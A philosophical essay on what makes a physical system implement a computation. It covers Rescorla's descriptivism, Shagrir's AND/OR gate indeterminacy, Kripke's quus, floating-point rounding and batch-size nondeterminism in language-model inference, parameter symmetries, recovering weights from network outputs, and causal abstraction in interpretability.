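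In *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), Neal Anderson and Piccinini return to mappings and defend the robust mapping account. Its main condition is that the changing physical states must carry exactly as much information about the unfolding computation as the formal states they map to. This seems to weigh against the running-count reading. After two inputs, the formal state "odd" leaves the final verdict open, but the chip's full contents already settle it because they include the other two inputs. If a defender of the reading adds the stored inputs to the formal state, however, this imbalance disappears, and some other condition has to exclude the reading.

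### Rescorla's descriptivism

Rescorla thinks that the others have misunderstood what a computational model is for. In his view, a system implements a model just in case the model accurately describes the system. He converts a model into a set of states, a set of inputs, a transition function that gives the next state for each state and input, and a starting state if there is one. The description is accurate if four things are true:

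1. Each state in the model is a possible state of the system.
2. Each input in the model is a possible input to the system.
3. If the system were in state s and received input i, it would go into the state that the transition function gives for s and i.
4. Without interference or malfunction, the system begins in the starting state.

The third clause repeats the counterfactual condition. The first distinguishes Rescorla's account from Chalmers's, since the states in a model may be quite specific, such as "the door is closed and the elevator is on the first floor".

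He illustrates the difference with an architect who orders an elevator that implements a four-state model. The engineer installs a box that never moves but has a red light inside. Pressing "up" turns the light off, and the box's transitions match the model's exactly. The engineer has read the philosophers and insists that the box implements the model, but the architect fires him.

Rescorla makes a similar point about arithmetic. Two physically identical machines turn the numerals "115" and "20" into "15". The first is in a society that counts in base ten, so it has correctly found the remainder of 115 divided by 20. The second is in a society that counts in base thirteen, where the numerals mean 187, 26 and 18, so its answer is wrong because the remainder is 5. So only the first machine implements a program whose instructions are about numbers.

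Searle's wall can't travel between floors or represent numbers, so it doesn't implement either model. But many models describe their states only by how they lead to one another, and Rescorla concedes that his account needs the same further conditions as everyone else's for these models. The intermediate steps of a network's algorithm are usually described this way. In the small network, for example, "same" and "different" are whatever states lead from the inputs to the output in the right way.

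Rescorla also admits that a model describes something only as people use it, and he compares the model to a recipe. The words "add salt" get their meaning from how English speakers use them, but whether the cook added salt is a plain fact. His admission therefore concedes less to Searle than it may seem to. Williams has a broader worry about bringing meaning into the reply to Putnam. She thinks we interpret only systems we already know to be computers, so what a system's states mean is a separate question from whether it implements any computation. I think the base-thirteen machine supports her only in part. The two machines clearly share a computation on numerals, even if their computations on numbers differ.

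### A chip running a network

Suppose someone reads a chip the way Putnam read the rock. They record the chip's exact physical conditions during four successive microseconds while it runs the small network on the input 1, 0, 0, 1, then map those conditions to four steps of a word processor. The mapping doesn't cover the conditions the chip would have gone into on the input 1, 1, 0, 1. It assigns no separate regions of the chip to the word processor's document and cursor. The conditions it groups together have nothing physical in common, and whoever wrote it had to work out what the word processor would do.

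The engineers' reading differs in each of these respects. It assigns 1 to one range of voltages and 0 to another, and the gates respond correctly to every combination, whether or not it comes up today. (An overheated chip makes errors, but Chalmers allows for exceptions in extraordinary circumstances.) At any moment each bit has its own cell. The engineers fixed the code before anyone ran the network, and built the chip for this purpose. Rescorla would add the qualification that a system doesn't strictly implement an idealised model. The chip therefore implements the network with its rounded weights, not the one with a weight of exactly 0.99.

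The running count is harder to exclude. Compare the inputs 1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 0, 1, 1. Both produce the same activations after the input: 1, 0, 0, 0 in the first layer, 1, 0, 1, 0 in the second, and 0.01 at the output. But after three inputs the count should be odd in the first case and even in the second, so no hidden unit or group of hidden units can hold it. The componential condition also prevents a defender from reading the count off the cells that store the inputs, because those cells already stand for the inputs and can't be used twice.

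This argument treats the count as one component alongside four stored inputs. If the defender instead describes the count as a two-state automaton that receives its inputs one by one, there is only one internal component, so there is nothing to keep separate. We then need either naturalness or Chalmers's unfinished idea of a uniform mechanism to reject this reading.

### What the conditions leave open

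For trained networks, the componential condition may exclude too much. In the network that Geiger and colleagues discuss, a step of the algorithm corresponds to a direction across many units. Two directions can involve the same units, so the steps needn't occupy the separate physical regions that the condition requires. Few researchers would accept that this common way of reading networks is illegitimate. But if it is legitimate, components can be independent without being in different places. Chalmers expected that some weaker kind of independence might be enough, but he didn't say how weak it could be without allowing trivial readings again.

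The conditions also don't guarantee that a system implements only one computation. Chalmers accepts that most systems implement more than one automaton. Every system implements an automaton with one state, and a computer can run several programs at once. He thinks our purposes may determine which description we use, while the system determines whether it is accurate. That is enough to reject Searle's claim about the wall, but not to establish the uniqueness thesis, because some devices meet all of these conditions for two different computations at the same level.

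## Can one device still be running several computations?

The conditions that exclude Searle's wall don't guarantee that a real machine implements only one computation. In cases of computational indeterminacy, one physical system meets all the agreed conditions for implementing several different computations at once. This claim is much weaker than Putnam's result, because it concerns a few readings of some systems, not every reading of every system. But one such case at a single level of description is enough to refute the uniqueness thesis, and an engineer could use these readings.

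### Where to put the threshold

In *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001), Shagrir describes a gate with two inputs and one output, all between 0 and 10 volts. The output is above 5 volts if both inputs are above 5, below 2.5 if both are below 2.5, and between 2.5 and 5 otherwise. The order of the inputs doesn't matter. In the table, "high", "low" and "middle" refer to these three ranges.

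| Inputs | Output | If 0 means "below 5 volts" | If 0 means "below 2.5 volts" |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

With the threshold at 5 volts, the gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it is an AND gate. With the threshold at 2.5 volts, it outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, so it is an OR gate. For example, inputs of 1 volt and 7 volts might produce an output of 4 volts. The inputs count as 0 and 1 under both thresholds, but the output counts as 0 under the first and 1 under the second.

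Both readings pass the tests that the rock failed. They hold for every input the gate could receive, including inputs it never receives. Each input and the output has its own wire. The groups are continuous ranges of one physical quantity, and nobody has to work out the answer before writing the mapping.

Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, extends the example to larger devices. Ned Block described a small adder made from an AND gate and an exclusive-OR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. The AND gate supplies the left digit of the sum and the exclusive-OR gate supplies the right, so 1 and 1 give 10, which is 2 in binary. One can build both gates with three voltage ranges so that each becomes an OR gate when the threshold moves down. Under that reading, 1 and 1 give 11, so the device isn't adding. Shagrir cites a proof by Fresco, Copeland and Wolf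 that, for circuits with five or more such gates, the two readings are almost certain to give different functions overall.

Even when a device computes the same function on two readings, it can perform a different computation on each reading during a particular run. Another of Shagrir's gates always gives an output in the lower of its two inputs' ranges, so it is an AND gate whether the middle range counts as 0 or as 1. But when both inputs are in the middle range, it computes 0 AND 0 = 0 on the first reading and 1 AND 1 = 1 on the second.

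Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker have a multiple-computations theorem in physics, according to which certain physical systems implement more than one computation simultaneously. According to Shagrir, they argued in 2019 that this undermines Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum heat released by erasing information. Roughly, how much information a process erases can depend on how we group its states, but the heat it gives off can't. Whatever this means for Landauer's principle, we can't measure the heat to find out which of two computational interpretations is correct, because there is only one process to measure.

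Shagrir allows that his three-range gates would be expensive and that physical systems may often implement only one automaton of a given size. Ordinary digital chips avoid the problem because their designers keep voltages well above or below the threshold. But a trained network's activations are often graded, so a researcher who wants to say a unit has "detected" something has to decide how high the activation must be.

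### What counts as a 1

Swapping the labels 0 and 1, as Schweizer does, renames the groups without changing them. A neuron with two inputs that fires only when both are high computes AND if "high" means 1. If "low" means 1, the same neuron computes OR, because its output is low whenever at least one input is low.

If we may choose the labels separately for each input and for the output, the neuron computes eight of the sixteen possible functions from two binary digits to one. Each of the three wires has two possible labellings, and every combination of labellings gives a different function. In all eight functions, one of the four input combinations gets a different output from the other three. Exclusive OR gives 0 for two input combinations and 1 for the other two, so no labelling can produce it. Schweizer (2012), in *Physical Instantiation and the Propositional Attitudes*, credits Block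 with using this limit against the idea that a device can be interpreted as computing any function.

Changing the labels often makes no important difference. In the small network that matches pairs, we could swap the labels "same" and "different" on both intermediate steps. We would then say the network checks whether the first pair differs, whether the second pair differs, and whether those two results agree. Most people would call this the same algorithm in different words. Moving a threshold changes more, because it changes which physical differences count.

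### Does meaning or function settle it?

Shagrir thinks that the content of a system's states, meaning what they represent, helps to determine what the system computes. His argument in the 2022 book runs as follows:

1. A physical system can implement several automata at once.
2. When we say what a system computes, we may count one of these automata in one setting and a different one in another.
3. So something besides implementation has to select the automaton.
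4. At least part of what selects it is the content of the system's states.

Shagrir's 2001 paper supports the second premise with an example about vision. Mary and Paul each have a brain component that computes depth from the difference between the two eyes' images. One of Mary's neurons has three stable ranges, so her component also implements an automaton that Paul's doesn't. A vision scientist would still give both components the same computational description, because the extra automaton has nothing to do with seeing depth.

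For the fourth premise, suppose low and middle outputs from the three-range gate both represent apples and high outputs represent oranges. Then the threshold belongs at 5 volts and the gate computes AND. If middle outputs represent oranges instead, the gate computes OR. Shagrir thinks some changes of content don't affect the computation. Replacing apples and oranges with green and red, for example, wouldn't change it, because the same voltages would still be grouped together.

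We can test this answer on the neuron. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir connects a similar gate to touch sensors on an arm. For the neuron, we can imagine two arms:

- In the first, a sensor's signal is high when something presses on it, and the arm moves when the neuron fires. It therefore moves only if something presses on both sensors.
- In the second, a sensor's signal is high until something presses on it, and the arm moves when the neuron stops firing. Pressure on either sensor is enough.

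The neurons are identical, but it seems natural to explain the first arm by saying that its neuron computes AND, and the second by saying that its neuron computes OR. Shagrir attributes the difference to what the signals represent.

Frances Egan argues in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the gate's computation is fully determined once we've specified its behaviour at each voltage. How the gate responds is an ordinary causal fact, and so is which voltage arrives when something presses on a sensor. She calls talk of what the signals represent a "gloss" on these facts.

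Egan seems right that causal facts are enough to distinguish the two arms. But those include facts about the sensors, which are outside the gate. She also holds that a computational theory specifies the mathematical function a system computes, and a table of voltages doesn't determine whether that function is AND or OR. Shagrir argued, in the commentary Egan was answering, that if computational theories don't distinguish AND from OR, the mathematical function is also a gloss.

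A more exact account of representation doesn't help much with the labels. Geiger and colleagues use three criteria from earlier work by Harding. An internal state represents a property if it carries information about that property, the system uses the information for its task, and the state could misrepresent the property. In the first arm, the neuron's firing meets all three criteria for representing "something is pressing on both sensors". The arm uses the information to control when it moves, and a faulty sensor could make the neuron fire when nothing is pressing on both.

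But the neuron's silence meets the same criteria for "at least one sensor is free". This description combines two absences of pressure with OR, and it carries exactly the same information as the first, which combines two pressures with AND. The criteria are more useful for thresholds, because whether a system uses a middle voltage in the same way as a low one is a fact about the system.

Piccinini agrees with Shagrir that something outside the gate has to select the computation, but he thinks the gate's function in a larger mechanism is enough to select it. The relevant surroundings might be a keyboard and a display, or sensory receptors and muscle fibres. If the three-range gate drives an arm that moves only when the output is high, the gate computes AND. Likewise, the neuron's surroundings give us a reason to describe it as an AND gate in the first arm and an OR gate in the second.

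Shagrir objects that we can group movements in more than one way too. Suppose that a middle output moves the arm a little and a high output moves it a lot. If a small movement counts as movement, the gate computes OR, and if it doesn't, the gate computes AND. We could group movements by whether they reach an apple, but a medium movement may reach only small apples. Hemmo and Shenker argue that this leads to an infinite regress. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2025) have since proposed that a system's function in its environment can determine which computation it performs.

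The regress is a problem for Shagrir as well. If a low output represents no fruit, a middle output a small orange and a high output a large one, we still have to decide whether small and large oranges count as the same content. We can use representation to group voltages only if we have already grouped the things they represent.

Shagrir also describes a case in which content and function conflict. Low outputs represent apples and all others represent oranges, but the arm moves only on high outputs. He says OR explains how the device sorts fruit, but allows that AND might explain how it moves the arm. He counts this in favour of content, because scientists use computations to explain tasks such as detecting edges in an image. But the example seems to show only that the relevant computation depends on what we're trying to explain.

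### Something common to both readings, or both at once

In *Rejecting the Received View*, Dewhurst declines to label the gate AND or OR. He thinks a table of voltages is enough to identify what the gate computes, and that 0 and 1 belong to a more abstract description that we add. He also thinks that bringing in representation would make computation depend on an observer. He borrows Daniel Dennett's example of a vending machine that accepts both American quarters and Panamanian coins of the same size and weight. Whether its internal state means "quarter" depends on things outside the machine, such as which country it is in.

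This works well for the neuron. The description "the output is high if both inputs are high, and otherwise low" fits both labellings and leaves out nothing physical.

This view is harder to accept in other cases. If the table lists actual voltages, two machines that work at different voltages never perform the same computation. Dimitri Coelho Mollo therefore replaces the voltages with neutral labels, such as A, B and C for the three ranges. But a two-range gate and a three-range gate still count as computationally different, even if both are used only as AND gates. Coelho Mollo accepts this because the three-range gate can do more. Shagrir thinks this result defeats the purpose of computational description. A gate that responded differently to 0–1 volts and 1.5–3 volts would be computationally different from the others for that reason alone, however we used it.

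In his 2001 paper, Shagrir also questions whether there is always a deeper table. A gate might carry one computation in its currents and another in its temperature. But he suggests that the temperature could depend on the size of the currents, in which case a detailed enough table of currents would cover both.

For a trained network, the most detailed table is the network's own arithmetic. Two networks with slightly different weights would then perform different computations, so it would be false to say that several language models add numbers by the same algorithm. Dewhurst's approach gives a determinate answer, but interpretability researchers usually ask a different question.

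Pluralists say the gate computes both AND and OR. Shagrir attributes one version of this view to Marcin Miłkowski, who suggests that a system's computational structure includes every automaton it implements. Shagrir himself thinks that implementation is entirely objective and that a system can implement several automata at once, but that content determines which one counts as the system's computation.

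Schweizer denies that either reading is a fact about the device. An organ is a kidney because of what it does to blood and waste products, he argues, but a computer's inputs are symbols that somebody has to interpret.

The contrast seems too sharp, because "the output goes above 5 volts only when both inputs are above 5" is also a statement about causes and effects, as is the corresponding statement about 2.5 volts. So a pluralist can treat both readings of the neuron as objective once someone has stated the labelling, which supports the limited-family thesis.

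Curtis-Trudel (2022) defends determinacy, but according to Shagrir he does so by appealing to an explanatory perspective. From the perspective of someone explaining the first arm, the neuron computes AND. A pluralist could accept this too, since choosing one reading from a given perspective doesn't make the other false.

### A mistake or a different rule?

So far, each reading has fitted its device perfectly. Real systems raise another problem, because they may fit a simple rule almost perfectly and some other rule exactly.

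Saul Kripke gave the best-known example in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. Kripke defines a function, "quus", which gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All the person's past answers fit both functions. Kripke asks what makes it true that they meant plus all along, and so should now answer 125, not 5, when adding 68 and 57.

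For a machine, the counterfactual condition appears to settle whether it computes plus or quus. A calculator that would output 125 for 68 + 57 isn't computing quus, even if nobody ever enters those numbers. But on this view, a machine computes whatever function matches the outputs it would give, so it could never make a mistake. Kripke anticipated this reply, arguing that machines are finite and sometimes break down, and that what counts as a breakdown depends on what the designer intended.

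Schweizer gives the example of a pocket calculator that accepts numbers of up to six digits, so it can't add a million to a million. We can call it an approximate adder or say that it exactly computes a function with a limited range. He thinks that how much of addition a device has to cover depends on our purposes. He also points out that nothing can violate a law of nature. A computer that is set on fire stops running its word processor but still obeys the laws of physics, so those laws don't provide the standard by which it has failed.

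Geiger and colleagues raise the problem for neural networks. They imagine a network that follows the pair-matching algorithm, except that one mismatched pair puts it into the state that a match normally produces.

For example, suppose that in the small network, the first-layer unit that calculates x4 − x3 is stuck at zero. When the second pair is 0, 1, the later units then receive the same values as they would for two equal numbers. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the network outputs zero, which means "yes", when the correct answer is "no". It gives the wrong answer on the four of its sixteen inputs that end in 0, 1.

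But the damaged network follows another algorithm without exception. It checks whether the first two numbers are equal, whether the third is no greater than the fourth, and whether those two results agree. This rule is about as simple as the original and isn't contrived the way quus is.

By Geiger and colleagues' definition of implementation, a network like this strictly speaking implements the rival algorithm, not the original. They offer some reasons the original might still explain more. It may be simpler, or ascribing simpler algorithms in general may lead to better predictions. The larger system around the network may also treat the odd response as an error and tend to correct it.

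Simplicity doesn't help much with the stuck unit. Correction may help if training continues on the inputs that the network gets wrong, but a finished network no longer corrects its errors. A second network, trained on the rival task from the start, could also behave identically at every unit. The first network would then be defective and the second would be working perfectly, even though there would be no present physical difference between them.

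*Miscomputing Individualistically* argues that a mechanistic account can explain computational errors without reference to anything outside the system, and that accounts based on external factors have difficulty explaining them. This is plausible for a calculator, because its designer gave each part a job that it can fail to do. It's less convincing for a trained network, where nobody assigned a job to any particular unit.

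The other answers don't solve the problem either. Dewhurst's table records what the damaged network does, not what it ought to do. Pluralism allows many true readings, but the original algorithm isn't one of them because the network doesn't follow it on all inputs.

An appeal to content is nearly circular. We can say that the network misrepresents 0, 1 as a matching pair only if we already prefer the original algorithm to the rival that fits better, so misrepresentation can't be our reason for choosing the original. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that misrepresentation seems to depend on giving some algorithms priority over others that may be more accurate.

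Whoever sets the task can decide that "yes" is a mistake on 1, 1, 0, 1. For a trained network, this is usually the developers who chose the training objective. Their choice is a fact about the network's history and use, not about its present weights. It determines only which output is correct, not whether the network should reach it by comparing pairs or counting 1s.

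## What do the chip and the weights fix?

An ordinary digital chip keeps its voltages well away from the threshold between 0 and 1, so for practical purposes we can take its bits as given. It's less obvious how far the bits determine the numbers they stand for, the function the network computes, and the algorithm it uses to compute that function.

### From bits to numbers

Computers usually store a network's weights and activations in a floating-point format, which is a binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, several bits give an exponent, and the rest give a fraction. Engineers use several of these formats, and the same bits can stand for a different number in each.

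The bit pattern 0011111111000000 represents different numbers in different formats. Bfloat16, a sixteen-bit format common in AI, has eight exponent bits after the sign. In this pattern they are 01111111, or 127, and subtracting the format's offset of 127 gives an exponent of 0. The last seven bits, 1000000, add one half to 1, so the pattern means 1.5. Float16 has only five exponent bits, which here are 01111, or 15. Its offset is 15, so the exponent is again 0, but the last ten bits add 960/1024 to 1, so the pattern means 1.9375. Read as a plain whole number, the pattern means 16,320.

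The memory cells would hold these bits in the same way whatever they meant, but the arithmetic circuits are built for a particular number format. If a bfloat16 multiplier receives this pattern twice, it produces the bfloat16 pattern for 2.25, which is 1.5 times 1.5. Under the float16 reading, the same circuit would be a very bad multiplier, because it would have multiplied 1.9375 by itself and got 2.03125 instead of about 3.75.

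The chip's circuitry narrows down which numbers its patterns can stand for. If the chip had only an adder, we could double the number each pattern stands for and it would still add correctly. Doubling fails with a multiplier, which turns two copies of the pattern for 1.5 into the pattern for 2.25. With the values doubled, it would be multiplying 3 by 3 and getting 4.5 instead of 9.

We still have some freedom in how we interpret the patterns. If we read each pattern that usually stands for a positive number as the logarithm of that number, the multiplier would be adding, and the adder would be doing something more complicated. As with swapping the labels on an AND gate, this renames the operations without changing which patterns lead to which.

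The format is a convention in that engineers could have built circuits that use a different one, but a user can't change it by thinking of the bits differently.

### Rounding

The number format determines how far the chip has to round the small network's weight of 0.99. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the network should output 0.01, and any output above zero means "no".

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Nearest value to 0.99 | Output on 1, 1, 0, 1 |
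|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 8 | 23 | 0.99000001 | 0.0100 |
| float16 | 5 | 10 | 0.99023438 | 0.0098 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 0.98828125 | 0.0117 |
| a common 8-bit format | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first three formats give slightly different outputs but the same yes-or-no answer. In the 8-bit format, the weight becomes exactly 1, and the answer is "yes" for all sixteen inputs.

Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In bfloat16, the next number after 1 is 1.0078125. If we add the two small numbers first, we get 0.0043, which is just over half of that gap, so adding 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078125. If we add 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds back to 1 again.

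### The same weights with different outputs

A large network adds up thousands of products for each activation. To save time, the software splits these sums among many parts of the chip. The split can depend on the type and number of chips and on the batch size, the number of requests the chip processes together.

These differences should matter least under greedy decoding, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token. Yuan and colleagues tested four language models this way in twelve set-ups, varying the type of GPU (the chip that runs most large networks), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). On AIME'24, a set of competition maths problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation across the set-ups of 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16, 5.74 in float16 and zero in float32. Float32 still left small differences on other tests.

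The variation is so large partly because the model writes thousands of tokens per problem, and one early change can affect everything after it. In one example, a run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run put "have" slightly ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that the order of addition varies with the timing of parallel threads. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, disputes this. Repeating the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU gives the same bits every time. Thinking Machines instead attributes the nondeterminism to the batch size, which changes with how busy a server is.

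To test this, the company sent the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times and got eighty different answers. All thousand responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all thousand responses matched. This is good evidence for its explanation, at least in this set-up.

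A smaller experiment in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) supports this. It compared a small model's choices of next token in batches of 1 and 32. Changing the batch size altered 62 of 32,640 choices in float16, while repeating a run with the same batch size altered none. In all 62 cases, the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other. The same operations gave identical bits in both batch sizes on an Apple chip, so this dependence comes from how the software organises the sums and isn't an inevitable result of rounding.

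The phrase "the function that a deployed model computes" is ambiguous. The weights define a function on real numbers, which no chip computes exactly. A chip computes a rounded version of it, and which version depends on the chip, the software and the batch size as well as the weights. Because batch size can change with the number of people using a server, the answer one user gets can depend on how many others are using it.

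However, this doesn't give an observer any choice, because there are several physical processes here, each with a definite result, whereas Shagrir's gate had one physical process that fitted two computations.

If we count every rounding difference, a model computes a different function whenever its batch size changes. It's more natural to ignore small errors. In *When does a control system compute?*, Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026) count a physical process as computing only if its result matches the mathematics within an error that depends on the problem. But someone has to decide how much error to allow, and when two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny error can change the answer.

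### Networks without a number format

In an analogue network, physical quantities replace stored numbers. One common design represents each input by a voltage and each weight by a conductance, which measures how easily current flows through a component. The current through the component is the voltage times the conductance. For example, 0.2 volts across 2 microsiemens gives 0.4 microamps, and 0.1 volts across 3 microsiemens gives 0.3 microamps. If both currents flow into the same wire, it carries 0.7 microamps, which is the weighted sum of the inputs.

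The physical quantities here are themselves related in the way the network's mathematics describes, so there are no bit patterns to decode. There is also no order of addition. We still have to choose a unit, such as letting one microamp stand for 1, but that only rescales the numbers.

However, an analogue weight isn't an exact number, because conductances drift and currents are noisy. A digital gate corrects a voltage that is slightly off, but an analogue circuit passes the error on. If a weight is meant to be 0.99 but varies between 0.98 and 1.00, the physical facts determine a range of functions rather than one. An analogue version of the small network might work on some runs and fail on others.

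Horsman and colleagues accept analogue devices as computers if the error is small enough and something, not necessarily a person, uses the result. For example, they treat a steam engine as the user of its centrifugal governor, whose spinning balls control the valve that supplies the steam. They conclude that all control systems compute to some degree, which makes their notion of computing very broad.

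### Different weights with the same function

Even if we ignore rounding, different weights can define exactly the same function. A parameter symmetry is a change to a network's weights that leaves its input-output function unchanged.

A rectified unit replaces negative values with zero. If its incoming weight is 2 and its outgoing weight is 3, then on an input of 5 its activation is 10 and it passes on 30. If we change the weights to 4 and 1.5, the activation is 20, but the unit still passes on 30. On an input of −5, it passes on 0 either way. We can multiply the incoming weight by any positive number and divide the outgoing weight by the same number without changing what the unit passes on. If the unit has a bias, which is a constant that it adds before rectifying, we have to multiply that too. So the function from inputs to outputs doesn't determine whether the activation on an input of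 5 is 10, 20 or any other positive number.

We can also reorder the units in a layer, as long as their weights move with them. The small network has two hidden layers of four units each, so it has 24 × 24 = 576 arrangements, and we can rescale each one in infinitely many ways.

Transformers have further symmetries. An attention head, the part that decides which earlier tokens to use, compares a "query" vector with a "key" vector by multiplying their matching entries and adding the products. If we double the queries and halve the keys, the result is the same. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) gives the general rule that the result stays the same if we apply any invertible change of basis to a head's queries and the matching inverse change to its keys. Some ways of encoding token positions allow fewer changes, but simple rescaling still works with a common one, according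 to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026).

Rotating a model's whole internal vector space sometimes leaves its outputs unchanged. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Suppose this vector is (3, 4) and a later component reads its first entry with weights (1, 0). If we rotate the space by 90 degrees, the vector becomes (−4, 3) and the weights become (0, 1), so the component still gets 3. *ARO* (2026) describes this symmetry for models that use RMSNorm, a step that rescales a vector according to its length, which rotation doesn't change. The same rotation has to apply to the input embeddings, every layer and the output.

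Not every part of a transformer allows this. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) points out that biases, another kind of normalisation, and functions applied to each entry separately can all break these symmetries. Rectified units, for instance, generally can't be mixed by a rotation. (Whether this makes neurons the natural units of a network is a separate question.)

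These symmetries matter for interpretability because some measurements change when the function doesn't. *Same Function, Different Gradients* shows that rescaling queries and keys can change which heads have the largest gradients. Gradients measure how strongly small changes to the weights affect the training objective. A researcher who used them to rank heads by importance could therefore get different rankings from two models that always give the same output.

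### Recovering weights from behaviour

Héctor Sussmann showed in 1992 that symmetries like these are the only freedom in the weights of some networks. His result covers networks with one hidden layer, no redundant units, and units that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. If two such networks have the same function, their weights can differ only by reordering the hidden units and flipping signs. Reversing the signs of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights has no effect on the function because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). A network with ten hidden units therefore has 2<sup>10</sup> × 10!, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent settings.

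*Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* (Fefferman and Markel, 1994) extended the result to deeper tanh networks whose weights avoid certain coincidences, such as two units in the same layer having biases of equal size.

Rectified units need a different argument. Suppose a unit has an incoming weight of 2, a bias of −4 and an outgoing weight of 3. A graph of what it passes on is flat until the input reaches 2, and then rises with a slope of 6. From this graph, we can tell where the unit switches on and that its two weights multiply to 6, but because of the rescaling symmetry, weights of 4 and 1.5 with a bias of −8 would produce the same graph.

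Rolnick and Körding (2019) apply this idea to deep networks in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*. When a network has many input variables, each unit in the first layer switches on along a flat boundary, and the boundaries of later units bend where they cross earlier ones. The positions and bends of these boundaries reveal the weights, up to reordering and rescaling of the units. The proof assumes that each unit's boundary crosses those of the units connected to it and that the function changes visibly at every boundary, and it excludes a vanishingly small set of networks. In experiments, Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with up to four layers, and most of the second layer of two-layer networks, just by querying them.

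Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, study networks with one output, at least two units in each earlier layer, and layers that never get wider from input to output. They prove that every such architecture has at least one network whose function determines its weights, up to reordering and rescaling, among almost all networks of that architecture. The proof doesn't show that every network of that architecture has this property.

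The small network, for example, has layers of the right widths but an additional symmetry. Its second layer calculates a − b, b − a, a and b, where a and b are non-negative measures of how much each pair differs. If the four activations are u1 to u4, then u1 − u2 − u3 + u4 is always zero, so we can add it to the output unit's sum without changing the result. This changes the output weights from 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99 to 2, 0, −1.99 and 0.01.

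On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the second layer takes the values 0, 1, 0, 1. The original network calculates 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, while the altered network gets 0.01 from the last unit alone. In exact arithmetic, the two networks agree on every input, including fractions, yet only the original uses the unit for b − a.

Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) call such additional freedoms hidden symmetries in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*. They prove that this kind arises whenever a layer's activations lie in a space with fewer dimensions than the layer has units. Another kind arises when two connected units are never active together, so the weight between them never affects the output.

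Grigsby and colleagues prove that, for any architecture with a hidden layer, a random choice of weights has some chance of producing hidden symmetries. They also prove that there is some chance of having none if no hidden layer is narrower than the input. In their experiments with random weights, hidden symmetries became more common in deeper networks and less common as the layers and input became wider together. We can't infer from these results how common hidden symmetries are after training.

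The theorems also assume that we know the function over a continuous range of inputs. But the small network has only sixteen inputs in normal use, and a language model receives tokens from a finite list. Many more changes to the weights are then possible without changing the outputs on those inputs. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes one kind of change. For example, if two inputs are equal in all the data, we can add 5 to the weight on one and subtract 5 from the weight on the other without affecting any output on that data.

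### Why the weights don't give an algorithm

An interpretability researcher usually already has the weights. Apart from rounding, the weights determine every activation on every input. They also determine what would happen if someone changed an activation during a run, which the input-output function does not. If we set the unit for b − a to zero on the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the original network's answer changes from "no" to "yes", but the altered network still answers "no".

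Even so, most people would say that both versions run the same three-step algorithm. Their first layers are identical, and both compare the same two results to produce an output. Networks with different weights can share an algorithm in this sense, so we need an implementation mapping as well as a list of the weights to identify which algorithm a network runs.

The weights do give some guidance. The first two units in the first layer show which member of the first pair is larger, but the second layer uses only their sum, which doesn't carry that information. This is a good reason to treat the two units as a single variable that means "same" or "different", much as the next gate in a chip gives us a reason to group voltages.

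In a trained network, later layers may respond to many differences between activations, some strongly and some hardly at all. The weights determine the size of each response, but not how small a response has to be before an algorithmic description of the network can leave it out.

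## How is it tested whether a network runs a given algorithm?

The weights determine how a network would respond to any change in its activations, and researchers can use those responses to test claims about its algorithm. Suppose an algorithm has a step that checks whether two objects are the same. If the network runs this algorithm, some of its activations should encode the result of that step, and changing them to encode a different result should change the output as it would in the algorithm.

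Causal abstraction is an exact version of this idea. A simpler causal model abstracts a detailed one when interventions on both have matching effects. Interpretability researchers now commonly use this relation as a working definition of "implements."

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model has variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that computes its value from the values of other variables. The three-step algorithm for matching pairs is a causal model whose variables are the four inputs, a result for each pair, and the verdict. The verdict's mechanism is "yes if the two results agree, otherwise no". The small network is also a causal model, with mechanisms given by its weights.

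An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a fixed value. On the input 0, 0, 0, 0, both of the algorithm's results are "same" and the verdict is "yes". If we fix the second result at "different", it no longer depends on the third and fourth inputs, and the verdict becomes "no".

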